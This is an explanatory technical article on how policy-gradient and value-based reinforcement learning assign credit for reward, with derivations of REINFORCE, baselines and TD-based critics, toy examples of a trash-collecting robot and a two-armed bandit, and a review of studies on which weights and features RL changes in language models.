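# How policy-gradient and value-based updates credit the computations behind reward

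## Where reward enters the training of an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error instead of from worked examples. The system acts, a person or a program scores the result with a number called reward, and a training program uses that number to change how the system acts. Researchers have trained game-playing programs and walking robots this way, and AI companies now train language models with it too. The system is usually a neural network, a large function whose output depends on its input and on many adjustable numbers called weights.

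When a network trained with reward has become good at its task, we can ask what in the network the reward strengthened and whether the network now wants reward. The second question gets most of the attention, partly because people and dogs want their rewards, so the word "reward" suggests that the network does too. But any answer to it depends on the first question, which is about where training uses the reward value and which weights change as a result.

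### A robot that picks up trash

The example here is a robot trained to put trash in a trash can. It receives a reward of 1 for each piece of trash that lands in the can and 0 for everything else. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a widely discussed essay by an AI safety researcher, imagines a person who trains such a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in the can. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describe a similar robot that searches for empty cans, waits for someone to bring it one, or drives home to recharge, with the number of cans collected as its reward.

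The *state*, written $s$, is the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, where the trash is, and how full the battery is. An *action*, $a$, is one thing the robot can do next, such as driving forward or closing its gripper. A *trajectory* records a whole run, $(s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots, s_T, a_T)$. The robot has a camera image rather than the state itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, first describes an agent that receives observations and builds an internal state from them, then makes the common simplifying assumption that the observation reveals the state. The distinction between observation and state matters again once reward can be among the observations.

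The *policy*, $\pi$, is a function that maps the robot's observations to probabilities of actions. With a wrapper right in front of the gripper, the policy might give 0.6 to closing the gripper, 0.3 to driving forward and 0.1 to turning, and the robot's software picks one at random with those probabilities. When the policy is a neural network, changing its weights changes the probabilities.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point on. Usually later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. With $r_t$ for the reward that follows action $a_t$, the return from step $t$ is

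$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the next three actions bring rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and no reward follows, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$.

The return can't be known in advance, because the policy picks actions at random and the robot sometimes drops a wrapper, so the theory works with averages. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the robot follows its policy from there. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Suppose the robot is holding a wrapper. Heading for the can has an action value of 0.9, and wandering off has 0.5, since the robot may still come back. If the policy picks each of them half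 the time, $V$ is 0.7, so heading for the can has an advantage of 0.2 and wandering off has one of −0.2. All of these values depend on the policy the robot follows.

The *gradient* of a quantity that depends on the weights lists, for each weight, how fast the quantity would rise if that weight increased slightly. The quantity might be the probability of closing the gripper when there is a wrapper in front of it. To increase the quantity, a program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the weights, and to decrease it, the program subtracts one. Nearly all methods that train neural networks with reward work this way, but they differ in which quantity they change and how the reward affects the size of the change. The underlying problem is deciding how much each action, and through it each weight, should change because of a reward, which researchers call *credit assignment*.

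Methods also differ in whether they learn a model of their environment, which predicts where an action such as driving forward will lead and what reward it will bring. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) calls a method *model-free* if it learns how to act without learning a model, and *model-based* if it learns a model and uses it to work out how to act.

### The training algorithm and the trained policy

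Writers often say that the agent maximizes reward. This is ambiguous because "agent" can mean the program that changes the weights or the trained network.

Murphy uses "agent" to cover a good deal of learning machinery as well as the part that acts. Murphy writes that "the goal of the agent is to choose a policy", namely the one with the highest expected sum of rewards, so the agent can't be just the policy. In Murphy's diagram of an agent, observations, actions and rewards all go into a store, which supplies the data for learning the policy. The agent even computes the rewards itself, by comparing its internal state with a goal. In Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, a course lecture from April 2026, the goal is to learn a policy that maximizes expected reward. The method starts with some policy, runs it to collect a batch of data, uses the batch to improve the policy, and repeats.

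The *training algorithm* is the program that runs this loop, and the *trained policy* is the network with the weights that the loop produces. The trash robot's training algorithm could run on a server in another building, with a log of camera images, actions and button presses, while the policy runs on the robot and receives only camera images. If we copy the weights to a second robot in an office with no button and freeze them, its policy will give the same action probabilities as the first robot's for the same images, because reward was never an input to the policy.

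"It maximizes reward" is a fair, if generous, description of how the training algorithm is designed. A policy-gradient algorithm follows noisy estimates of the direction that increases expected return, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the maximum. Applied to the trained policy, the phrase could mean only that the policy collects a lot of reward, which anyone can check by counting button presses. It could also mean that the policy is directed at reward, and would choose the button press over the trash in the can if it couldn't have both. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if, roughly, it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Counting button presses during training can't show whether an agent has that preference, because the press and the trash in the can always occurred together.

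Turner collects sentences from well-known texts as evidence that the field thinks the policy itself is trying to get reward. In one of them, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore give the agent the job of finding a policy that maximizes long-run reinforcement. That sentence doesn't seem to express this view, since something whose job is to *find* a policy is a training algorithm. Some writers surely do mean that the trained network is trying to get reward, but readers often can't tell from the wording alone whether a claim is about the network or the training algorithm.

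### Three routes for one number

When a wrapper drops into the can and the person presses the button, the computer stores a reward of 1. This number can affect a network as a multiplier, a target or an input.

Reward scales the change to the policy's weights. For each action in the trajectory, the training algorithm computes the gradient that would make that action more probable, which depends on the action and the current weights. It then moves the weights along that gradient by an amount proportional to the return. A return of 2 makes the step twice as long as a return of 1, a return of 0 produces no step, and a negative return moves the weights the other way. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, works this way. Stanford's lecture describes the update as the gradient from imitation learning (training a network to copy a demonstrator) weighted by reward. Here the network copies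 its own past behavior, more strongly where the reward was higher. The policy network doesn't need to receive the reward or compute it.

When the reward serves as a target, the 1 is the right answer to a prediction problem. Suppose a network takes in the camera image from just before the drop and estimates the return at 0.7. The training algorithm shifts the weights so that the same image yields something closer to 1. (At earlier moments the target is usually the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next moment, and the gap between target and prediction is the *TD error*.) As when the reward serves as a multiplier, the update multiplies a gradient by a number that contains the reward. But here the gradient is that of a prediction rather than an action's probability, and the update shrinks as the prediction improves, reaching zero when the network already predicts 1. Plain REINFORCE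 gives the action another push for every wrapper, even if a thousand have gone in before.

How a learned prediction affects behavior depends on how the engineer uses it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, separates *value-based* methods, which define the policy implicitly through a value function, from *policy optimization*, which represents the policy explicitly and adjusts its parameters. Q-learning is value-based. Its network predicts action values and the robot takes the action with the highest one, so a change in the predictions can directly change what the robot does. *Actor-critic* methods have an actor that picks actions and a critic that predicts return. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, classifies them separately because they search for a policy by gradient and also estimate a value function. In these methods, the critic's predictions usually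 serve only to compute the actor's updates, so an engineer can delete a separate critic after training without changing how the robot acts.

When reward is an input, the policy receives the 1 along with the next camera image, and no weight has to change. If the network has a memory, a 1 after a wrapper and a 0 after a glass bottle can alter its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output, so that it goes after wrappers and leaves bottles alone for the rest of the run. But training must already have made the network respond to the input in that way, and that training typically also used reward as a multiplier or a target.

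de Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, draws a related contrast. In the standard setup reward both teaches and is the target, whereas in the alternative on the slides reward signals are observations, evidence about a hidden parameter that fixes what has value. An agent built like that could revise its values by inference, with no reward involved, much as a person who wants a donut may want it less after reading "600 calories" on the box. It's an account of how to model valuing and not one of the standard training algorithms, but it does bring out how much more a system can do with a reward that it observes than with one that only scales its updates.

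Many algorithms combine these routes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method, uses reward as a target for its critic. It also compares reward with the critic's predictions and uses the result as a multiplier in the actor's update. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) uses reward only to train its critic. The actor then learns from the critic's gradient, which describes how the predicted value would change if the action changed slightly.

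| Method | Multiplier on the policy's update | Target for a predictor | Input to the policy | Source of actions after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Yes | No | No | Policy network |
| GRPO (for language models) | Yes, relative to a group average | No | No | The language model |
| PPO and similar actor-critics | Yes, relative to the critic's predictions | Yes, for the critic | No | Actor |
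| Q-learning | No | Yes | No | The highest predicted action value |
| DDPG | No, the actor follows the critic's gradient | Yes, for the critic | No | Actor |
| Networks with memory that receive their last reward | Depends on the training algorithm | Depends on the training algorithm | Yes | Policy network, given past rewards |

The table's entries describe the usual form of each method, but variants are possible. For example, an engineer could feed the last reward to a PPO actor, and the PPO row would then have a yes in every column.

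### The same loop on language models

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models covering work up to July 2026, describes how developers now train models on problems with checkable answers. The language model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model writes several answers to the same problem, a checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the better answers and lowers it for those in the worse ones. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-R1 made well known, compares each answer's score with its group's average and needs no critic.

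The reward arrives only at the end, and GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Zhang puts the average length of DeepSeek-R1's answers at about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, so a single right-or-wrong reward sets the credit for about 23,000 actions. When the model also uses tools, a run can last dozens of turns. In one software-engineering setup in the survey, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. PPO's critic can give different tokens different credit, but an accurate critic is hard to train for sequences this long.

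Usually, the checker's result goes to the training algorithm and never appears in the text that the model reads. For a model trained with GRPO, reward therefore acts only as a multiplier in the update. This separation is slightly less clear for coding agents, which run tests as they work and get the results back as text. If the final reward also depends on tests, the model observes something close to its reward during the run.

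## What one REINFORCE update does to a network

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, multiplies the gradient of an action's log-probability by the reward, so the reward's effect on the network depends on that gradient. PPO and GRPO are based on the same product.

### Deriving the update

Write $\theta$ for all the policy's weights together, $\tau$ for a trajectory and $R(\tau)$ for its return. Let $p_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that the robot goes through exactly that trajectory when it follows the policy with those weights. The quantity to increase is the expected return:

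$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

The weights appear only in $p_\theta(\tau)$. Changing them makes some runs more common and others rarer, but a run in which one wrapper lands in the can has a return of 1 whatever the weights are. The gradient is therefore $\sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$.

Nobody can compute that sum directly, since it covers every possible run. What a program can do is run the robot many times and take averages, so the sum has to become an average over runs. The derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, which gives $\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \nabla p_\theta(\tau) / p_\theta(\tau)$, or

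$$\nabla p_\theta(\tau) = p_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau).$$

This is the log-derivative identity. Substituting it puts the factor $p_\theta(\tau)$ back into the sum, and a sum weighted by the probabilities of the runs is an expected value:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) \right]$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probability of the first state, the probability of each action in its state, and the probability of each next state after that action. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the action terms contain the weights. The rest have a gradient of zero, which leaves

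$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

The formula has no term for how a wrapper falls or what makes the person press the button, so the program can estimate the gradient without modeling either.

The logarithm also corrects for how often the policy tries each action. If the policy closes the gripper one time in ten, each example of closing it counts ten times as much as it would with $\nabla \pi$ alone, because $\nabla \log \pi$ is $\nabla \pi$ divided by $\pi$.

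### One update

The program records a run and adds up its rewards. For each action it computes $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ by backpropagation, the standard procedure for finding how each weight in a network affects an output. Then it multiplies by the return and moves the weights, with a small step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

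In practice, REINFORCE averages over a batch of runs, then discards them and collects new ones, because the formula is an average over runs from the *current* policy.

This update uses the return as a plain number and never differentiates it, so the return can come from a person's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or from a test suite that jumps from fail to pass. Computing a separate gradient for every action would be slow, so the usual implementation, which Stanford's lecture recommends, uses a single "surrogate" objective: the sum of the log-probabilities, each multiplied by its recorded return. Standard software differentiates this objective and treats the returns as constants.

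### Rewards that came before the action

The lecture gives the example of a simulated humanoid rewarded for its forward velocity. In one run, it takes a large step backwards and then a small step forwards. Suppose the rewards are −3 and 1. The run's return is −2, so the update above makes both steps less probable, even though the step forwards can't have caused the earlier −3. The usual remedy is to weight each action by the sum of the rewards from that moment on. The step backwards still gets a weight of −2, but the step forwards now gets 1.

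OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a page of proofs from its teaching site on reinforcement learning, shows that the omitted terms average to zero. Hold fixed everything that happened up to state $s$, including an earlier reward $r$. The policy now draws an action, and the expected contribution of $r$ to the update is

$$r \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = r \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = r\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

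The action probabilities sum to 1 for any weights, so their gradients sum to zero. The earlier −3 lowers the probability of whichever action happens to come next, but these changes average to zero over many runs. They only add noise to a single run's update, so leaving them out removes that noise without changing the average update.

The same argument doesn't remove *later* rewards, because a later reward carries information about which action the robot took. OpenAI compares this to someone who chooses each morning, with even odds, between going for a jog and going to work early. Knowing what happened yesterday leaves the odds at 50–50, but knowing that the person went to work early today tells us that they didn't jog. Once we condition on a later reward, the actions no longer occur with the policy's probabilities, so the terms need not cancel, and REINFORCE learns entirely from what remains.

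### A discount factor that most programs leave out

Another common shortcut does change the average. When later rewards count for less, the correct gradient of the expected discounted return, counting steps from $t = 0$, is

$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right],$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$. Most programs keep the discounting inside $G_t$ but drop the $\gamma^t$ in front. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that factor would shrink the update for the 500th action to less than 1% of its size, so there is an obvious attraction in dropping it.

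Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that for any $\gamma$ below 1 the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function at all. Their counterexample has two decisions in a row with one weight for each, and the only reward, of 1, comes from choosing the right action both times. With $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability, the expected update is

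$$\big(\gamma\, \sigma'(\theta_1)\, \sigma(\theta_2),\ \ \sigma(\theta_1)\, \sigma'(\theta_2)\big).$$

When $\gamma \neq 1$, this is not the gradient of any smooth function. If it were, the rate at which the $\theta_1$ component changes with $\theta_2$ would equal the rate at which the $\theta_2$ component changes with $\theta_1$, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Here one rate is $\gamma\, \sigma'(\theta_1)\, \sigma'(\theta_2)$ and the other is $\sigma'(\theta_1)\, \sigma'(\theta_2)$.

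They also constructed a task in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. One weight sets the probability $p$ of the same action everywhere, and $\gamma = 0$, so $G_t$ contains only the next reward. At the first decision, this action's immediate reward is 2 higher than the alternative's. At the second, it is 4 lower, but the action leads to much more reward later. The two decisions contribute $2p(1-p)$ and $-4p(1-p)$ to the update, so $p$ falls towards 0 and the total return falls towards −99, although always taking the action would return 99. Restoring the factor $\gamma^t$ would make only the first decision count, and $p$ would rise towards 1.

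The example is extreme, and the problem disappears when $\gamma = 1$ or when an episode has only one step. Still, Nota and Thomas reviewed eight papers on well-known algorithms, and only one acknowledged leaving the factor out. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the *undiscounted* return. Either way, "it maximizes discounted reward" can be false of the training algorithm as well as of the trained policy.

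### From the action to the weights

Take a single weight $w_{ij}$, which carries the output $x_i$ of one unit in the network to another unit $j$. Write $z_j$ for the total input of unit $j$. When the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the return from there is $G$, REINFORCE changes this weight by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \alpha\, G\, x_i\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial z_j}.$$

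The factor $\alpha G$ is the same for every weight in the network. The other two factors determine how the change is divided among the weights, and neither depends on what caused the reward. A weight doesn't change if its sending unit was inactive or if its receiving unit has no influence on the action's probability. Every other weight changes in proportion to its influence on the log-probability of the sampled action, whether its sending unit detects trash or the color of the wall.

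The common summary that reward strengthens the computations that led to the action is a decent approximation, but the gradient measures how a small change to each weight would affect the action's probability, not how much the weight contributed to it. A positive return also shifts weights that made the sampled action less likely, so that they lower its probability less. A weight of exactly 0 contributed nothing but can still change as much as any other.

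### Trash, a blue wall and a button

Suppose the robot's whole policy is one sigmoid unit with three inputs, each 1 or 0: trash in view, blue wall in view, and reward button in view. The probability of grabbing is $p = \sigma(w \cdot x)$. All three weights start at 0, so $p$ is 0.5 whatever the robot sees. The step size is 0.1. The gradient of the log-probability of grabbing is $(1 - p)\,x$.

The robot sees trash in front of a blue wall, so $x = (1, 1, 0)$. It happens to grab, the trash ends up in the can, and the return is 1. The update is $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times (1, 1, 0)$, and the weights become $(0.05, 0.05, 0)$.

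The weights were all 0, so they had no influence on the grab, which came from a random draw. The update still raised the wall's weight to 0.05, the same as the weight for trash, although the wall had nothing to do with the reward. The reward of 1 came from somebody pressing the button, but the button's weight didn't change because the button was out of view. If it had been in view, its weight would also be 0.05.

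Later, the robot passes a blue wall with no trash, so $x = (0, 1, 0)$. The probability of grabbing is now $\sigma(0.05) \approx 0.5125$. The robot grabs, scratches the wall, and the return is −1. The blue weight changes by $0.1 \times (-1) \times 0.4875 = -0.04875$ and falls to 0.00125, while the trash weight stays at 0.05. The probabilities of grabbing have gone as follows:

| In view | At the start | After the grab with trash and blue wall | After the grab with blue wall only |
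|---|---|---|---|
| Trash and blue wall | 0.5 | 0.5250 | 0.5128 |
| Trash only | 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.5125 |
| Blue wall only | 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.5003 |
| Button only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The updates distinguished the two features only because the robot grabbed at a bare wall. If trash and blue walls had always appeared together in training, the two inputs would always have been equal, and so would the updates to their weights. The weights might both reach 2. The robot would then grab trash by blue walls 98% of the time, but it would also grab at bare blue walls 88% of the time. More training of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because every return multiplies both inputs equally. The updates can differ only if training includes cases where one feature appears without the other.

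If the grab at the bare wall had returned 0 instead of −1, plain REINFORCE would have multiplied the gradient by 0 and left the blue weight at 0.05, unless the program first subtracted a baseline from the return. A successful grab of trash away from any blue wall would have helped by raising the trash weight to about 0.099 without changing the blue weight. The scale of the inputs also affects the update. If the robot's software had coded a blue wall as 2 instead of 1, the first update would have moved the blue weight twice as far as the trash weight, although both were equally good predictors of reward.

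### How an update spreads to other situations

After the first grab in the example, the robot was more likely to grab at bare blue walls, where it had never grabbed before. Updates to large networks spread in the same way. If an update follows action $a$ in state $s$ with return $G$, the log-probability of some other action $a'$ in some other state $s'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s') \approx \alpha\, G\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s').$$

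The dot product on the right multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the results. It's large when both actions depend on the same weights in the same direction, zero when they share none, and negative when weight changes that favor one action work against the other. Researchers call the table of these products for all pairs of inputs the *neural tangent kernel*, though they usually define it for the network's raw outputs instead of log-probabilities.

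In the example, the gradient for the first grab was $0.5 \times (1, 1, 0)$, and the gradient for grabbing at a bare blue wall was $0.5 \times (0, 1, 0)$. Their dot product is 0.25, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.025 in log-probability, and the actual rise was 0.0247. With only the button in view, the dot product is 0 and the log-probability doesn't change. In a deep network, the shared weights belong to hidden units, so the gradients for two situations that look unrelated to a person may overlap a good deal. The formula holds only for small steps, and the kernel changes as the weights change.

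In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured what happens to a model's old skills when it learns a new one. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. They then tested the language model on unrelated benchmarks and the robot policy on opening and closing drawers. As the new skill improved, the old scores hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source.

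Forgetting tracked how far the model's output probabilities on the *new* task had moved from their starting values. A curve based on that distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification test and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its sampling. It reweights answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution near the starting point, while training on outside answers can lead to one much farther away. In the small test, supervised training on answers built to be as close as possible to the original model's behavior caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the multiplier isn't what protects old skills. Scores on old benchmarks are also a narrow check, since they can show lost abilities but not, for example, a new habit that doesn't lower the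 score.

### What changes inside language models

The formula for a single weight suggests that an update should reach nearly every weight in a network. An influential measurement seemed to show otherwise. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights hadn't changed. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero the figure was 86%, after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. (Several of the algorithms in the comparison, such as DPO, learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers and not from sampled rewards, but the PPO and GRPO models showed the same pattern.)

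The changed weights were spread across almost all the network's matrices. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only these weights, they got nearly the same model, with equal or better test scores. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that most weights get almost no gradient because the model trains on text close to what it already writes.

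The later paper *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) contradicts that explanation. It measured the gradients directly and found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at every step. Rounding then erases the changes. Models usually run in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits, in which a weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that's about 0.00008. A typical step in this kind of training is about 0.000003, so changing the stored value would take about 26 steps in the same direction.

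Steps are this uniform because of Adam, the optimizer that most language-model training uses. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with a small influence on the action can move about as far as one with a large influence. The direction of the step still comes from the gradient.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted the unchanged weights again with a more careful test for equality and found between 36% and 92%. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate. But the paper doesn't attribute the sparsity entirely to rounding, because the training software keeps a high-precision copy of the weights in which small changes can accumulate. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer the overlap was about 0.58,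 compared with about 0.44 expected by chance. This moderate effect suggests that where the visible changes occur depends partly on the starting model, not just on what earned reward.

The number of changed weights doesn't show how many independent directions the changes span. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes had nearly full rank, meaning that they spanned almost as many directions as the matrices allow. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that in Olmo-3-7B the changes acted along very few directions, on average about 1.6 per matrix. These results are less opposed than they look, because rank counts a weak direction as much as a strong one, while the Olmo measure counts strong directions more. The Olmo changes were also made through a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that allows at most 64 directions. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study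 of a chess model with an adapter, likewise found low-rank changes, with 86.2% of their total size in the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately.

In Olmo, the strongest directions favored "Okay", newlines and similar tokens at the start of an answer. The original model reached the trained model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark when it continued from the first few tokens of the trained model's answer, while the trained model did little better than the original when it continued from the original's opening. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) similarly found that, across whole answers, training substantially shifts the probabilities at only a small share of tokens and that the gains depend on those tokens. The shift is usually towards a token that was already plausible.

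These effects can depend on very small parts of a network. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined Qwen3 models that answer after an empty "thinking" section in the prompt. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. Only five to seven heads per model, out of 448 in the smallest, gave the empty section at least 10% of their attention. The change from reinforcement learning passed through the heads that attend to that section.

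In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the features of a small Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features that people can often name. Roughly ten features accounted for most of the change, mainly in late layers. The features that grew represented arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and formula delimiters, while those that shrank included features for the people, objects and units in the problem.

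Du and colleagues then added the growing features directly to the original model's activations, without any training. Accuracy under a grader that also required the right answer format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy with format ignored changed much less. We would expect this from the REINFORCE formula, since the return multiplies the term for every token in a rewarded answer, and every rewarded answer contained the tokens that make it readable to the grader. Longer training also improved the mathematics, raising accuracy with format ignored from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further steps. These models are small, and larger ones may have had the format right before training.

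None of these studies measures whether the components to which the policy gradient gives the most credit are the ones that produce correct answers. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a method called integrated policy gradient. The method uses the same product of advantage and log-probability gradient, but takes the gradient with respect to the network's activations instead of its weights. It then adds up the results as each activation goes from zero to its actual value. The weights stay frozen, so the scores show where credit falls in a trained model, not what training changed.

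In a Qwen mathematics model, switching off the features with the highest scores cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%. Switching off random features cut it only to 59.8%, and on a test that didn't involve reasoning, the top features mattered no more than random ones. So the credit carries information about what produces right answers. But when Li and colleagues compared their top neurons with a list made by switching off groups of neurons and observing the results, only 30.5% were on both lists. Chance would give 6.4%, and the other attribution methods they tried gave 7% to 9%.

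## How baselines and advantages make credit relative

Plain REINFORCE strengthens an action after any positive return, even one lower than expected, and makes no update after a return of 0. Most training programs first subtract a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the expected return, from the actual return and multiply the update by the difference. With a baseline of 0.5, a grab at the bare blue wall that returned 0 would get a multiplier of −0.5, and the blue-wall weight would fall from 0.05 to about 0.026.

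### Why the average update stays the same

A baseline $b$ can depend on the state $s$ but not on the action $a$. With $G$ for the return that follows the action, the average update in that state is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G-b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[G\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] - b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

The last term is zero by the same cancellation that lets us drop rewards from before the action. The cancellation fails if $b$ varies with the action, because $b$ then can't be factored out of the average. For example, a "baseline" equal to the action value $Q(s,a)$ would cancel the whole average update and leave only noise.

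### Two arms that pay 10 and 11

The standard toy problem for questions like this is the *bandit*, named after the slot machine, in which each action ("arm") pays a reward and the run ends. Suppose that one arm always pays 10 and the other always pays 11. The policy has a single weight, the logit $\theta$, and picks the better arm with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. It starts at $\theta = 0$, so both arms have a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for the better arm and −0.5 for the worse one. With a step size of 0.01, the logit changes as follows:

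| Arm sampled | Reward | Change with no baseline | Change with a baseline of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 10 | −0.05 | +0.0025 |
| Better | 11 | +0.055 | +0.0025 |
| Average of the two | 10.5 | +0.0025 | +0.0025 |

Without a baseline, sampling the worse arm moves the logit 0.05 towards that arm, and the policy improves only because sampling the better arm moves the logit slightly further in the other direction. The spread of the updates is 21 times their average. If the probabilities stayed at 0.5, the program would need about 440 samples before the accumulated improvement was as large as the accumulated noise. With the baseline, there is no noise because both samples move the logit towards the better arm by the same amount.

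With a baseline of 10.5, the reward of 10 made the action that earned it less likely. In a deep network, the same multiplier scales the update to every weight, so changing it from 10 to −0.5 reverses the direction of every weight's change. Whatever computations led the network to choose the worse arm, the update makes them favor that arm less, whereas without the baseline it would make them favor it more.

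The obvious baseline is the value function $V(s)$, the average return from the state, which makes the multiplier an estimate of the advantage. Suppose the policy has learned to pick the better arm 90% of the time, so $V$ is 10.9. The usual reward of 11 now moves the logit only 0.0001 towards the better arm, while a rare reward of 10 moves it 0.0081 in the same direction. If the policy always picked the better arm, $V$ would be 11 and the reward would not move the logit.

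The total reward a policy has collected is a poor guide to how much reward has shaped it. With a good baseline, updates come mostly from returns that were better or worse than usual. A robot that reliably puts wrappers in the can may collect thousands of rewards late in training that barely change its weights. The behavior doesn't fade, because a zero update leaves the weights where they are.

### Learning the baseline with a critic

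In a bandit, a program could use a running average of rewards as the baseline. A robot passes through many states with different expected returns, so actor-critic methods train a second function, the critic, to predict the return from each state. In the simplest version, the program waits until the run ends, then moves the critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ towards the return $G_t$ that followed. It multiplies the actor's update by $G_t - V(s_t)$.

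The program can also update the critic without waiting, using the next prediction in place of the rewards still to come. The gap is the TD (temporal-difference) error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

To train the critic, the program treats $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ as a fixed target and moves $V(s_t)$ towards it. This is *bootstrapping*, because the program uses one prediction to train another. Q-learning trains action values in a similar way.

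The TD error can also serve as the actor's multiplier. Earlier, the robot holding a wrapper had a value of 0.7, and heading for the can had an advantage of 0.2. Suppose its value at the can is 0.9 and $\gamma = 1$. Heading for the can brings no reward, but the TD error is $0 + 0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$, so the update strengthens that action before any reward arrives. When the wrapper drops in, the reward of 1 ends the run and the TD error is $1 + 0 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The critic had already predicted most of this reward, so the action right before it gets less credit than heading for the can.

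If the critic's predictions are exact, the TD error equals the advantage on average. If they are wrong, the two places where the critic appears have different effects. An error in $V(s_t)$ only adds noise to the actor's update, because $V(s_t)$ doesn't depend on the action and the proof above applies. An error in $V(s_{t+1})$ changes the average update, because the action influences which state comes next. A critic that overrates places with blue walls would strengthen the actions that lead to them, with no reward involved. (If actor and critic share weights, training the critic also changes the actor directly.)

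### Generalized advantage estimation

The full return avoids relying on the critic for $V(s_{t+1})$, but it contains all the luck in the rest of the run. *Generalized advantage estimation* lets the engineer choose a point in between, by adding up later TD errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

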